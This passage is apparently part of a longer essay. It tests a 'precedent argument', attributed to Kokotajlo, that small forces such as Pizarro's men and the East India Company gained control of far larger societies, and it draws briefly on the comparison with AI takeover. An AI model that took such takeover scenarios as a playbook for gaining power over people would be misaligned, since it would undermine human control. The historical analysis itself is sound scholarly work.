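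The Spaniards entered Cajamarca on 15 November and found the town almost empty. Long, low buildings surrounded its main square, which had few ways out. Pizarro hid his men in the buildings and invited Atahualpa to visit. The next afternoon Atahualpa left his main army outside the town and set out on a litter with several thousand attendants, who carried few weapons or none. Late in the day he stopped short of the square and almost put off the visit until morning, but changed his mind.

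A friar, Vicente de Valverde, came out with an interpreter, told Atahualpa to accept Christianity and handed him a religious book, which Atahualpa threw to the ground. At a signal, the Spaniards fired their guns and charged from the doorways. The attendants stood too close together to defend themselves, and many died in the crush at the exits. Spaniards cut down the nobles carrying Atahualpa's litter, but others stepped in to hold it up until Pizarro pulled him from it. The Spaniards had only a few small cannon and about a dozen handguns, and they did most of the killing with swords and lances, although Kokotajlo's summary attributes the killing of the retinue to a volley of gunfire. The lower Spanish counts put the Inca dead at about 2,000, and no Spaniard died.

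The army outside did not attack. Kokotajlo thinks the new weapons confused and frightened the soldiers, who also did not want to risk their ruler's life. Another possible reason is that many of the leading men had died in the square, and Atahualpa, the person who could have ordered a counterattack, was now a prisoner. He soon told his soldiers not to resist, since he expected to buy his freedom. His other large forces, under the generals Chalcuchima and Quisquis, were at Hatun Xauxa and Cuzco, several weeks' march to the south.

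Pizarro's plan was skilful, but it could work only if Atahualpa came into the square, lightly guarded, before the Spaniards lost their nerve or their hiding places became known. If Atahualpa had camped outside for the night, as he nearly did, Pizarro would have faced a large army in open country. Skill and luck both contributed, but we can't tell from a single afternoon how much each mattered.

### Eight months of orders from a prisoner

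Atahualpa offered to fill a room once with gold and twice with silver in return for his freedom. The Spaniards let him keep his servants, receive lords and send out commands. Treasure arrived from across the empire, and the furnaces at Cajamarca yielded about six tonnes of gold and almost twelve of silver. The wait gave Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, time to arrive from Panama with about 150 more men.

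The captive's authority protected Spaniards far from Cajamarca. In February 1533 a party of three set out for Cuzco. Pizarro's brother Hernando had left on 5 January to collect gold from the shrine of Pachacamac on the coast and to bring in Chalcuchima. Perales Munguía reproduces accounts of this journey by Hernando and his companion Miguel de Estete. One of Atahualpa's nobles travelled with them, and near Hatun Xauxa he advised the Spaniards to march in formation in case Chalcuchima meant to fight. From a hill they saw a crowd in the town's enormous square, so dark that they first thought something had burned there. Hernando and Estete both put it at about 100,000 people.

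Chalcuchima, one of the empire's best generals, was away subduing some chiefs. A son of Huayna Capac persuaded him to meet Hernando the next day. Chalcuchima's own troops held the region, and he resisted going to Cajamarca at first, but he left with the small Spanish party on 20 March and became a prisoner as well.

Even in captivity, Atahualpa's most urgent aim was to keep his brother Huascar off the throne. The Spaniards wanted to hear both brothers' claims, which gave Huascar a chance to outbid him. The guards holding Huascar prisoner killed him, and the Spanish accounts say that Atahualpa sent the order from Cajamarca. The killing removed an obvious alternative ruler for people to unite behind against the Spaniards. It also gave Huascar's surviving supporters another reason to prefer the Spaniards to Atahualpa.

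Once Pizarro had captured Atahualpa, he did not have to persuade or reward each governor as he would an ally, because the governors were already used to obeying Atahualpa. Through them he obtained gold and safe passage and kept the Inca army from attacking. But he gained no soldiers willing to fight for him, and the arrangement could end with Atahualpa's death. Tlaxcala's alliance with Cortés, by contrast, survived the death of Maxixcatl, its strongest supporter, but it obliged the Spaniards to fight Tlaxcala's enemies.

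At Cajamarca, 168 men gained influence over millions before their force had grown at all, which does not fit Kokotajlo's snowball model. They could do this because so much authority rested with Atahualpa, whom they captured. But central authority alone does not explain why their influence lasted, since the Mexica revolted while Cortés still held Moctezuma. Atahualpa's generals waited, perhaps because the civil war had left them no agreed successor to follow.

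In July 1533 the Spaniards heard that an army was coming to free Atahualpa. Scouts went to look for it, but Pizarro had Atahualpa strangled before they returned. They had found no army. The Spaniards then made another son of Huayna Capac their client ruler, but he died within a few months, on the march south. His title had not made the road safe, and armed men gathered near Bonbon, north of Hatun Xauxa, to avenge Atahualpa. In a version that Bravo Guerreira takes from the chronicler Pedro Cieza de León, they killed an Inca prince who was scouting for Pizarro, calling him a traitor to his country and kin.

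### Help against the army of Quito

After Atahualpa's death, his generals were at war with the Spaniards, and Huascar's side could join the Spaniards against them. Bravo Guerreira quotes Pedro Sancho, Pizarro's secretary, who wrote that the people of Hatun Xauxa celebrated the Spaniards' arrival because they expected it to end their slavery under "foreign people". Retreating soldiers had burned the storehouses there. When some hid in the town, the inhabitants pointed them out for the Spaniards to kill.

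The foreigners in this passage were the soldiers from Quito who had fought for Atahualpa. Manco, a young son of Huayna Capac who joined Pizarro near Cuzco, used similar language. In Sancho's account, he promised to give every help in driving out the men of Quito, because they were his enemies and he did not want to live under outsiders. Manco belonged to the royal house and wanted his own side of the family to recover Inca rule. Sancho was writing for a Spanish audience and had good reason to present Pizarro's men as liberators, but the grievance he recorded was about the civil war that had just ended.

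The Spaniards could also alienate potential allies. While Hernando de Soto was leading the advance party towards Cuzco, two envoys from the chief of Tarama, a district north of Hatun Xauxa, came to offer him 300 warriors. Soto suspected a trick, tortured them and sent them home mutilated. Bravo Guerreira uses this incident to explain the hostility that Pizarro met around Tarama and Bonbon. That explanation is unlikely, since the Spaniards had passed both places before Soto met the envoys. The episode still fits poorly with the diplomatic cunning that Kokotajlo attributes to the conquerors.

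Pizarro entered Cuzco on 15 November 1533, exactly a year after he entered Cajamarca, and soon had Manco crowned. Manco raised several thousand warriors, who helped the Spaniards drive Quisquis's army out of the region. At this stage Manco was a local ally fighting his own war, much as the Tlaxcalans had been. Once Quisquis had gone, Manco no longer needed the Spaniards' help, but they stayed in his capital and he became a client ruler.

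### The Huanca, the Cañari and the Chachapoya

The historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano argued in the 1970s that Andean peoples made the conquest possible because they hated the Incas. His main example was the Huanca, who lived around Hatun Xauxa. In Perales Munguía's summary, the Huanca had once been a powerful kingdom, and when their chiefs heard of Atahualpa's capture they sent Pizarro gifts and a message of alliance. They welcomed his brother with a great festival in March 1533 and stayed loyal to the Spaniards until 1554. In *Los Chachapoyas y Cañares de Chiara (Huamanga), aliados de España*, Espinoza Soriano extended the argument to other peoples, who in his words trembled with hatred at the very word "Inca".

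Most of the evidence for the Huanca alliance comes from the Huanca chiefs. Flores Núñez (2020), in *La participación indígena durante la revuelta de Francisco Hernández Girón (1553-1554)*, dates their petitions to 1558, 1560 and 1561, about a quarter of a century after the events. The chiefs listed the help they had given and stressed their loyalty to the Crown. One of them, Jerónimo Guacrapaucar, claimed that no other chief in the realm had served the Christians so warmly or for so long. People wrote such documents to obtain rewards, as the historian José Carlos de la Puente, cited by Perales Munguía, points out. The Huanca therefore had reason to describe their help as an alliance, though they may have given it under pressure, or only some chiefs may have given it.

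Perales Munguía also doubts that the festival of 1533 was held to welcome the Spaniards. Neither Hernando nor Estete wrote that the crowd had gathered for them, and at first nobody came out of the town to meet them. Estete mentioned officials who counted the people to see who had come to serve the army. Hatun Xauxa had been built for large state gatherings with dancing and drinking, and the Spaniards probably arrived during one. Perales Munguía makes a good case that the festival isn't evidence of a pact. But the Huanca may still have helped the Spaniards later that year, when Sancho saw the inhabitants of the town turn on Atahualpa's soldiers.

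Historians also disagree about motives. According to the ethnohistorian Udo Oberem, some groups wanted to escape Inca rule and others wanted help against one side in the civil war. D'Altroy puts more weight on the wish to escape, and told PBS that people generally rejected Inca rule at the first opportunity. In Flores Núñez's account, Gonzalo Lamana sees local elites as trying to survive and keep their position under a new power whose limits they understood. Lamana's explanation fits the Huanca petitions well and allows for chiefs who disliked both the Incas and the Spaniards.

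The Cañari and the Chachapoya had clearer reasons to take sides, since Atahualpa had recently attacked them. Huayna Capac had also resettled some of both peoples at Cuzco. As Pizarro approached the city, a man named Chilche came out with three Cañari and promised to serve the Christians until he died. Diego de Trujillo, an old soldier who recalled the scene in 1571, thought no more than fifty Cañari and Chachapoya joined the Spaniards in Cuzco. That was far fewer men than Tlaxcala sent against Tenochtitlan, but they knew the city and lived far from home among people they regarded as enemies.

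Other Cañari helped extend the conquest north. Sebastián de Benalcázar, one of Pizarro's captains, was on the coast when they complained to him that Atahualpa's general Rumiñavi was making constant war on them. They offered to guide the Spaniards and fight beside them. Benalcázar had also heard that Quito held a lot of gold, and he marched on the city.

The example of Guamán, a Chachapoya chief, shows how such an alliance could begin and what it could achieve. Atahualpa's men had brought him to Cajamarca as a prisoner around the time the Spaniards arrived. Pizarro had him and his people serve Spanish soldiers, and they marched part of the way to Cuzco before he asked permission to go home. When Alonso de Alvarado later entered Chachapoya country with only thirteen men, the inhabitants gave him gold and silver. The gift angered their neighbours, which tied the inhabitants more closely to the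 Spaniards. According to Cieza, 3,000 local warriors then fought beside Alvarado against the people of Chillao, and Guamán persuaded the defenders to make peace.

### Manco's war, 1536–37

The Pizarro brothers treated Manco as a source of gold, and imprisoned and insulted him in his own capital. In April 1536 he escaped from Cuzco by saying he would fetch more treasure. Within weeks he was besieging the city with an army that Spaniards estimated at 100,000 or more. Fewer than 200 Spaniards defended it, alongside Cañari, Chachapoya and some Incas who had quarrelled with Manco.

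By this time the Spaniards no longer had the advantage of surprise or a captive who could call off the attackers. Manco's forces burned much of Cuzco and, in Kokotajlo's account, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. His soldiers had learned to fight where horses were of little use. Manco still failed to take the city. Kokotajlo cites falling morale and loyalty among Manco's followers, many of whom were farmers who had to go home and plant. The siege ended in the spring of 1537, when Almagro returned from an expedition to Chile with several hundred men, and Manco withdrew into the mountains.

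Manco called on all the former subjects of the empire to join him, but some refused. The Chachapoya stayed with the Spaniards even after Alvarado had left their country to help the besieged cities. Guamán had just one Spaniard with him when he captured Manco's envoy, Cayotopa, and killed him and his companions as a warning to others. The story comes from Juan de Alvarado, the son of a Chachapoya chief, who asked the Crown in the early 1550s to reward him for his own services. Bravo Guerreira trusts what Juan wrote about Guamán because his request did not depend on it. But Juan did stand to gain if his province was known for its loyalty. His claim that only the Chachapoya did not dare to rise is hard to accept, since the Cañari stayed with the Spaniards too.

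Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui attacked Lima, the new Spanish capital on the coast, in 1536. He died in the assault, and his army withdrew. Spanish accounts give much of the credit to a charge by Pizarro's horsemen on open ground, but Andean people also fought for the city. Later witnesses said that one force came from Huaylas, a highland province to the north. Pizarro had taken a noblewoman from there, Quispe Sisa, as his companion, and her mother, Contarhuacho, reportedly sent the warriors. Flores Núñez cites the historian Marina Zuloaga, who found that the main chief of Huaylas stayed loyal to the Pizarro family until 1548. That loyalty makes a relief force plausible, but it doesn't show how large the force was or whether it arrived in time to affect the battle.

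### The skeletons at Puruchuco

Archaeologists excavated two cemeteries at Puruchuco, about seven miles from the centre of Lima, and found people who had died violently around this time. Murphy, Gaither and colleagues (2010), in *Violence and weapon‐related trauma at Puruchuco‐Huaquerones, Peru*, examined 258 skeletons of people over 15. They looked for injuries that had not begun to heal and so must date from around the time of death. The last column of the table uses the individual cases described in Science News' *Inca cemetery holds brutal glimpses of Spanish violence*.

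| Cemetery | Skeletons examined | Injured at about the time of death | Probably wounded by European weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57AS03 | 120 | 30 (25 per cent) | 5 |
| Huaquerones | 138 | 18 (13 per cent) | None |

One man from 57AS03 had two holes in his skull, with fractures typical of a low-velocity gunshot. Another had three small rectangular holes in the back of his head. They resemble holes in skulls from an English battlefield of 1461, which suggests a steel spike or the beak of a war hammer. Most of the other head injuries came from blunt blows, and Murphy and colleagues thought locally made maces or clubs were the most likely cause. They found no sword cuts, although Spanish documents describe the sword as a favoured weapon.

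If local people swung the clubs, they did most of the killing, even in a fight that involved Spanish guns and steel. Pringle suspects that Spanish chroniclers played down the number of their allies to look braver to readers at home. The missing sword cuts also fit the idea that few of the attackers were Spaniards. However, some of the dead may have had fatal sword wounds that cut only soft tissue and left no mark on the bones. Spaniards could also have used local clubs, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledged.

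Experts have disagreed about the blunt injuries. In BioEd Online's *Early gunshot victim uncovered*, the forensic anthropologist Al Harper says that at least ten skeletons had the left side of the face smashed in. He thought the shape of the wounds matched Spanish maces, which he described as iron balls on chains. If he was right, the attackers used European weapons far more often than the count of five suggests. An earlier tally in PBS's *The Producer's Story* found clear signs of Spanish weapons on only three of 70 individuals.

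All 18 injured people at Huaquerones had wounds from local weapons, and the researchers linked these injuries to fighting between Andean communities around the time the Spaniards arrived. The same kind of fighting could have killed some of the people in 57AS03. If such deaths were as common there as at Huaquerones, they would account for about 16 of the 30 injured people, leaving about 14 for the war with the Spaniards, including the five with wounds from European weapons. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that Spanish allies did not inflict all the injuries from local clubs.

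The dating is also imprecise. Pottery and other objects place the two cemeteries between about 1470 and 1540, so some of the dead may have died before Pizarro arrived. The excavators connected the hurried, shallow graves in 57AS03 with the attack on Lima in 1536. Risco Patiño and Menéndez (2025), in *Perturbaciones post mortem y reenterramientos en el Perú colonial temprano*, describe separate burials made within a short time, rather than a mass grave, and treat the link to the siege as a proposal. They date the cemetery to 1536–1570, so the violence could have come after the siege. The skeletons are good evidence that both European and local weapons killed people near Lima in the years of the conquest, but they cannot show who used the local ones.

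## Bankers, hired soldiers and client rulers: the East India Company

Most of the Indians who fought for the English East India Company did so for wages, whereas Cortés and Pizarro had relied on allies who wanted to defeat their own enemies. The Company therefore needed a steady income more than a common enemy. It found that income in Bengal, a rich province of the Mughal Empire, after the empire had begun to break up.

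### A market for protection

The Mughal emperors, who had ruled most of India, paid their commanders by assigning them a share of a region's taxes, which local landlords collected from the peasants. An emperor could move commanders between regions, which kept them from building a local power base. After the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, his successors lost this control. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) sorts the states that replaced the empire into two kinds. In Bengal, in Awadh on the Ganges plain and in Hyderabad in the south, the emperor's governors stayed in office and became independent in all but name. Elsewhere, military commanders took over. The Marathas of western India did so first, and in 1761 a general named Haidar Ali seized power in Mysore, in the south.

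The commanders had strong armies but poor, dry land, so they marched into the governors' provinces, which were richer and had weaker armies, and demanded money. The governors either paid them or paid someone else to keep them out. Roy calls this a market for protection. The Marathas invaded Bengal six times in the 1740s, and in 1751 its ruler, the nawab, agreed to pay them 1.2 million rupees a year to stay away.

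The Company entered this market late. A royal charter of 1600 gave its merchants a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and the right to wage war. Its London office had as few as 35 staff for much of the eighteenth century, the historian William Dalrymple notes in a 2026 essay in DT Next. In India it traded from fortified ports at Madras, Bombay and Calcutta. It fought the Mughals in 1686–90 and lost. Its first standing forces consisted of runaway sailors, prisoners, stray Europeans and part-time Indian farmers, according to *Origins of Colonialism* (Roy, 2025). From the late 1740s the Company and its French rival backed opposing claimants to thrones in south-eastern India, and both drilled Indian infantry for these wars.

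### The plot against the nawab

Siraj-ud-Daulah became nawab of Bengal in April 1756, at about 23. He objected that the Company was fortifying Calcutta without permission and sheltering people he wanted to arrest. Its employees also used the Company's duty-free passes for their private trade, which cost him revenue. When negotiations failed, he captured Calcutta in June. The Company's council in Madras sent Robert Clive with 900 Europeans and 1,500 sepoys, in a Royal Navy squadron under Admiral Charles Watson. They retook the city in January 1757. The nawab made peace the next month and restored the Company's privileges.

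By then the nawab had enemies at his own court. The Jagat Seths, the leading bankers of Bengal, feared that he would seize their fortune, according to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey*. Several generals, including Mir Jafar, were also discontented. According to a review for the Lowy Institute, Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) presents the battle of Plassey as a "palace coup" and reports that Bengali bankers paid the Company more than £4 million to remove the nawab.

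On this account, the bankers hired the Company, but the historians K. M. Mohsin and Sushil Chaudhury argue in Banglapedia's *Palashi, The Battle of* that the British drove the plot. In October 1756, before Clive had sailed, the Madras council told the expedition to join with anyone in Bengal who resented the nawab or had a claim to his place. In April 1757 a Company official near the court, Luke Scrafton, wrote that it would be glorious to have a nawab devoted to the Company. On 23 April the Company's committee in Calcutta adopted the coup as its policy. William Watts, the Company's representative at court, first supported another general, Yar Latif Khan, and then turned to Mir Jafar.

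It is uncertain whether Watts or Mir Jafar made the first approach. Watts told his father that he had gone to Mir Jafar, but the Company's official historian, Robert Orme, wrote that Mir Jafar had sent the proposal through an Armenian merchant. Watts had an obvious reason to claim the credit. The letters show that British officials went looking for a conspiracy and pushed it forward, but not that they could have created one. Mohsin and Chaudhury accept that a group at court was already trying to remove the nawab. The courtiers and the Company needed each other, because the courtiers had money and commanded much of the army, while the Company had troops that the nawab could not dismiss or arrest.

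Mir Jafar signed the agreement in early June. In return for the throne, he promised large payments to the Company, its armed forces and the committee in Calcutta. Umichand, a merchant who had carried messages for the plotters, threatened to expose them unless he received three million rupees. Clive had two treaties drawn up, a real one on white paper and a false one on red paper that promised Umichand the money. Admiral Watson refused to sign the false treaty, so someone else wrote his name on it.

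### The battle of Plassey

Clive marched on 13 June without knowing whether Mir Jafar would keep his side of the bargain. On 21 June he asked his officers whether to attack at once. Thirteen of the twenty, Clive among them, voted to wait, but he changed his mind soon afterwards. A message from Mir Jafar reached him the next afternoon, and he arrived at the village of Plassey that night.

The National Army Museum puts the nawab's army at about 50,000 men, 16,000 of them cavalry, with some 50 heavy guns. Clive had about 3,000 men, including 2,100 sepoys and about 800 Europeans, of whom 600, by the museum's count, belonged to a British Crown regiment. According to Banglapedia, about two-thirds of the nawab's army, under Mir Jafar, Yar Latif Khan and a third general, Rai Durlabh, stood and watched. That left roughly 17,000 men willing to fight, more than five for each of Clive's.

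Those men fought for hours on 23 June without a decisive result, and Clive reportedly considered withdrawing to Calcutta after dark. Then heavy rain soaked the nawab's gunpowder. The Company's gunners had covered theirs with tarpaulins, and their fire broke up an advance by the nawab's men. At about three o'clock a cannon ball killed Mir Mardan, the most important loyal commander. The nawab begged Mir Jafar for help. Mir Jafar advised him to stop fighting until the morning and passed the news to Clive, who attacked as the nawab's army was turning back. The Company had 22 men killed and 50 wounded, and inflicted more than 500 casualties.

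Clive's guns and sepoys held off the loyal third of the army until its leadership collapsed, but nothing in the day's fighting suggests that they could have beaten the whole army. His committee had decided to march early because it feared facing what it called "the united force of the country".

The victors had Siraj-ud-Daulah killed and made Mir Jafar nawab. Mir Jafar became a client ruler, backed by Company troops and enormously in debt to the Company for putting him in power.

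### Buxar and the revenue of Bengal

In 1760 the Company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who was less obedient. He built an army and quarrelled with the Company over its employees' untaxed trade. The Company drove him out in 1763 and restored Mir Jafar. Mir Qasim fled to Awadh, where the nawab and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, joined him in a war to recover Bengal.

The two sides met at Buxar, on the Ganges, in October 1764. About 7,000 Company troops faced some 40,000 opponents, and no bargain with an enemy general decided the result. The Company had more than 870 men killed, wounded or missing, about one in eight, compared with about one in forty at Plassey. Buxar is therefore much better evidence of the Company's fighting strength, but Plassey had made that strength possible, because the Company used its position in Bengal during the seven years between the battles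 to enlarge and train its army.

Shah Alam had little real power, but he could still grant offices that Indians recognised. In August 1765 he gave the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for a yearly payment. Landlords who had paid their taxes to the nawab's officials now paid them to the Company's. Pizarro had used Atahualpa's authority in a similar way, but that authority ended when Atahualpa died. Because the diwani was an office, the Company could hold it for as long as it controlled the territory.

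The diwani was more durable than anything the Company had gained from either battle. A client ruler could reward the Company only until his treasury ran out, and then it had to press him for more money or replace him. The diwani brought in money every year, though Bérubé (2020) points out in *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* that it also burdened the Company with the duties of a territorial empire. The Company could now use Indian taxes to pay soldiers and buy the Indian goods it shipped to Britain.

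The benefit was slow to arrive. In 1770 a famine made worse by the Company's negligence killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people, by Dalrymple's estimate in DT Next. The Company ran out of money in 1772, and Parliament advanced it £1.4 million the following year. Revenue grew later, when the Company recognised landlords' estates as property they could defend in court but auctioned the estates of those who failed to pay their taxes. The Permanent Settlement of 1793 extended this system across Bengal.

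Roy puts Bengal's revenue at closer to £2 million in the last days of the independent nawabs and at more than £5 million 25 years after the Company took over. He attributes the whole increase to the Company taking more from landlords, since the land produced no more than before. Bankers and officials bought estates from families that had kept armed men, so the people best able to resist the Company lost much of their local power.

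### How revenue became soldiers

After 1765, the Company grew in a cycle. It used land revenue to pay sepoys, who conquered territory or protected allied rulers. The conquered land yielded more revenue, and the allies paid subsidies or ceded land of their own. The revenue figures in the table and the army sizes from the late eighteenth century onwards are Roy's.

| Period | Company revenue in India | Company soldiers |
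|---|---|---|
| 1757 | No figure | About 3,000 at Plassey |
| Mid-1760s | £3 million | About 7,000 at Buxar |
| Late eighteenth century | £8 million in 1800 | 70,000 |
| 1808 | No figure | 153,000 |
| 1818–32 | £13 million in 1818 | 130,000 in 1832 |

The numbers for Plassey and Buxar cover only the men at each battle, while those for 1808 and 1832 cover the whole standing army, so the table exaggerates the growth. Dalrymple gives a higher figure of about 200,000 men by 1803, roughly twice the size of the British army. Roy's figure for 1808 comes from a parliamentary report and is probably more reliable. By either figure, the Company's army was dozens of times larger than the force that fought at Plassey.

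All the main Indian powers spent heavily on war. Military costs took 81 per cent of the Company's revenue in 1796–97, and about 80 per cent of the revenue of the Peshwa, the minister who headed the Marathas, around 1780. But the Company's revenue kept rising while, in one series that Roy cites, the Peshwa's fell from £4 million in 1765 to £2.1 million in 1813. If the Company still spent 81 per cent of its income on war in 1800, its military budget was about £6.5 million, well above the Peshwa's entire income. The direction of change is more reliable than the amounts. Roy acknowledges that the accounts of Indian states are hard to find and interpret, and one of his estimates for the Peshwa rests on a contemporary's impression.

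Even so, the Company could not pay for its wars out of income. Its debt rose from 120 per cent of annual revenue in 1793 to more than 300 per cent in 1809. It raised about 90 per cent of its war finance in India, although credit cost roughly half as much in England. Indian lenders therefore financed the Company's wars against Indian states. Those states borrowed too, but the Company had a growing tax base from which to repay.

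Subsidies from allies were a smaller part of the cycle than land revenue. In 1795 at least two-thirds of the Company's income came from its own territories. But Awadh's payments for its defence in the late 1780s and early 1790s came to about 74 per cent of Awadh's own revenue. A ruler who paid that much had little left for an army of his own, which made him still more dependent on the Company's.

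### Who the sepoys were

The Company recruited the core of its Bengal army from Brahmin and Rajput peasants, both high-status groups, in Awadh and Benares. The army observed caste distinctions in its barracks so that service would protect or raise a man's standing. In Bombay, recruiters deliberately sought men from lower in the caste hierarchy, and in Madras they allowed no single community to dominate.

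A sepoy could expect more reliable terms than most soldiers in rival armies. By the early nineteenth century, the Company's Bengal army was settling retired and disabled men on land, and its Madras army gave half-pay pensions after 22 years. Roy found no record of a pension plan in any Indian army. When money was short, Haidar Ali kept his cavalry's wages fixed but paid for fewer days, and expected the men to make up the difference from plunder. Many Maratha horsemen were irregulars who owned their mounts and received nothing if a horse died, so they had good reason to avoid the most dangerous fighting.

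Indian rulers also relied on commanders who raised and paid their own troops. At Panipat in 1761, where an Afghan-led coalition defeated the Marathas, a contemporary historian complained that commanders took no account of any soldiers but their own. The Company paid its men from one treasury and could give orders down a single chain of command. Sepoys sometimes mutinied, but they had no claim to a throne and could not take a province with them if they left. The Company had more control over them than Cortés had over his Tlaxcalan allies.

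Europeans made up a little over a quarter of Clive's army at Plassey and about an eighth of the Company's army at Buxar. As the army grew, Roy describes it as remaining a mass of Indian soldiers under a thin layer of European command.

### Hyderabad in 1798

Under a subsidiary alliance, an Indian ruler paid for Company troops stationed on his land and gave up an independent foreign policy. The Company had been selling protection to Awadh under similar arrangements for decades when Richard Wellesley became governor-general in 1798. He turned the practice into a system, starting with Hyderabad.

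The Nizam, the ruler of Hyderabad, had lost a war to the Marathas in 1795, and the Company had refused to help him. He had then enlarged a corps of Indian infantry under French officers. The corps worried Wellesley because Britain was at war with France. The Nizam still needed protection from the Marathas. In the treaty of September 1798, he agreed to keep six battalions of Company sepoys, pay about 2.4 million rupees a year for them and dismiss the French officers. The following month, Company troops surrounded the corps, whose men were already disputing their pay with their officers, and disarmed it with hardly any fighting.

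The Company had removed a hostile army and gained a garrison in Hyderabad at the Nizam's expense. In 1800 he replaced the yearly payment with a permanent grant of the land he had acquired as the Company's ally in two wars against Mysore. The bargain was reasonable for him. Roy lists Hyderabad as the one major power that the Company never fought, and the Nizam's family stayed on the throne. But he could no longer choose another protector if the Company demanded more.

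### The wars against Mysore and the Marathas

The Company's wars with Mysore show how much its position changed in thirty years. In the first, from 1767 to 1769, Mysore's ruler, Haidar Ali, brought his cavalry close to Madras and forced the Company to make peace. A second war, from 1780 to 1784, ended with each side returning what it had taken. In 1790 the Company attacked Haidar's son, Tipu Sultan, with Hyderabad and the Marathas as allies. Two years later Tipu gave up about half his territory. In 1799 the battalions that the Nizam was paying for marched on Mysore with the Company's own army, and Tipu died defending his capital, Seringapatam.

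The Company and Hyderabad took much of what remained of Tipu's state. They left the rest to another client ruler, a child of the dynasty that Haidar Ali had pushed aside. By Roy's estimates, Tipu's lands yielded £2.8 million a year in 1792, and the reduced Mysore of 1799 yielded about £0.4 million. That was too little to pay for an army like Tipu's.

Three years later, a conflict among the Marathas gave the Company an opening. Yashwant Rao Holkar, one of their leading chiefs, drove the Peshwa out of his capital, Poona. The Peshwa turned to the British and signed a subsidiary treaty at the end of 1802, and Company troops put him back in power the following spring. Two other Maratha rulers, Daulat Rao Sindhia and the Bhonsle raja of Berar, rejected a treaty that put their nominal head under British control. The Company went to war with them in August 1803.

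Sindhia's best infantry was trained in European methods and partly commanded by Europeans, so both sides used modern methods. The British commander won at Assaye that September against a Maratha army that Roy puts at 50,000, but he lost a large share of his force. Sindhia's senior French general, whom Sindhia distrusted, had already left his service. The Company captured Delhi in the same month, along with the aged Shah Alam. Both of the Company's opponents made peace by the end of the year.

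Holkar then fought on alone. He destroyed much of a British column in 1804, and in early 1805 the Company failed in four assaults on his ally's fort at Bharatpur. London, alarmed at the cost, recalled Wellesley, and the war ended in a compromise. The Company did not complete its defeat of the Marathas until 1818.

### Two lost armies and the question of size

The Company had survived worse defeats than those of 1804 and 1805. In the winter of 1778–79, officials in Bombay sent about 4,000 soldiers towards Poona to install a Peshwa of their choosing. A Maratha army, which Roy puts at 56,000, surrounded them at Wadgaon. To escape, their leaders signed an agreement to return territory the Company had taken in recent years. In September 1780 Haidar Ali and Tipu trapped a Company force of similar size at Pollilur, near Madras, and killed or captured nearly all of it.

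At that point the Company was at war with both Mysore and the Marathas, and Hyderabad had joined them against it. According to the Lowy Institute, Dalrymple thinks the Company would have been completely defeated if the three powers had held together, but the Marathas made a separate peace in 1782. Such a defeat is plausible for Madras and Bombay but less certain for Bengal, which was far from Mysore and had its own revenue and army. The Company sent troops and money from Bengal to Madras and Bombay, and the governor-general rejected the agreement made at Wadgaon.

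No small force could have lost on that scale twice in two years and carried on. By 1780 the Company had become one of the great powers of India, with a larger income than most of its enemies. Its later wars are evidence about how such a power expands, but they are little evidence about what a few hundred newcomers can do.

The years from 1756 to 1765 fit the precedent argument better. Clive left Madras with some 2,400 soldiers, and nine years later the Company controlled the revenue of tens of millions of people. Yet even then it had more support than the conquistadors did. The Royal Navy carried Clive to Bengal, bombarded the French fort at Chandernagore and protected his route to the sea. Crown soldiers also fought at Plassey. The Company itself was much larger than its force in Bengal, so when the nawab captured Calcutta, it could replace its losses from Madras, a thousand miles away.

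The conquest was slow enough that Mysore and the Marathas had decades to study the Company. They hired European officers, cast better cannon and drilled their infantry. They won battles with these improved armies but lost in the end, because the Company's revenue and army were growing faster than their own. This matters for the comparison with AI because time to study an opponent is of limited use if the opponent is gaining strength faster.

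### Dalrymple, Bayly and Roy

Dalrymple sees the rise of the Company above all as an act of corporate violence. He attributes it partly to the fragmentation of Mughal India, European military innovations and the Company's ability to raise money from shareholders. According to the Lowy Institute's review, the most important factor in his account is the support of the British Parliament, where Company men bought seats and about 40 per cent of members owned its stock. Dalrymple also stresses Indian collaboration, and argues that from 1780 the Company depended on money from financiers who saw more advantage in keeping it in power than in backing its Indian rivals.

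In Roy's summary, C. A. Bayly, a historian of north India, argued that the British gained control largely through alliances with Indians who expected to profit from them. On his account, the end of Mughal power produced regional states rather than anarchy, and the prosperous merchants, bankers and literate officials of these states shared interests with the Company. The Jagat Seths' part in the plot of 1757 fits this explanation well.

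Roy accepts that the alliances were real but thinks they don't explain why the Company won, since Indian rulers depended on bankers too. He also suspects that the causation often ran the other way, with bankers supporting whichever state already looked stable. His own explanation begins with geography. The Company held ports and river deltas with secure food supplies, and later Bengal, which yielded £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, compared with about £33 from the Peshwa's lands in 1800. Mysore and the Marathas struggled to tax dry country, fought their neighbours for money and gave away more of their revenue to commanders each time they fought.

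Fertile land alone was not enough, since the nawabs of Bengal and Awadh also had it. Roy argues that the Company, as an outsider, had no old obligations to the landlords and commanders who shared power with Indian rulers, so it could turn their privileges into property and sell it when they failed to pay. This argument explains the Company's growth after 1765 better than the other accounts do. It is less helpful in explaining how the Company gained Bengal, which took a conspiracy, a lucky victory at Plassey and a hard battle at Buxar.

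The Company conquered Mysore with the help of allies and without Tipu's consent, so Roy goes too far when he writes in his later book that "There never was a conquest of India", only alliances. The magazine Open also quotes Roy as writing that the Company came to rule "because many Indians wanted it to rule India". Merchants who moved to Calcutta or Bombay to escape Maratha raids may well have wanted it, but the peasants who starved in 1770 had no say.

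Roy's debt figures are a useful check on Dalrymple's account of Parliament's role. The loan of 1773 may have saved the Company from bankruptcy, and the navy protected its ports throughout, but Indian taxpayers and lenders provided most of the money for its wars. Access to that money was the Company's largest advantage over its rivals in 1800, and it had acquired this advantage in India since 1757. Clive had brought ships, cannon and a few thousand men, and had used them to help a discontented general take a throne.

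## What the allies received, and when they could no longer turn back

By 1805 the East India Company taxed Bengal directly and had a larger army than any Indian state, so few would deny that it controlled much of India. Premise 1 of the precedent argument, that small forces gained control of much larger societies, is harder to apply to Mexico and Peru, because most people there went on living under their own lords for decades after the fall of Tenochtitlan and the capture of Atahualpa.

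### An unfinished conquest

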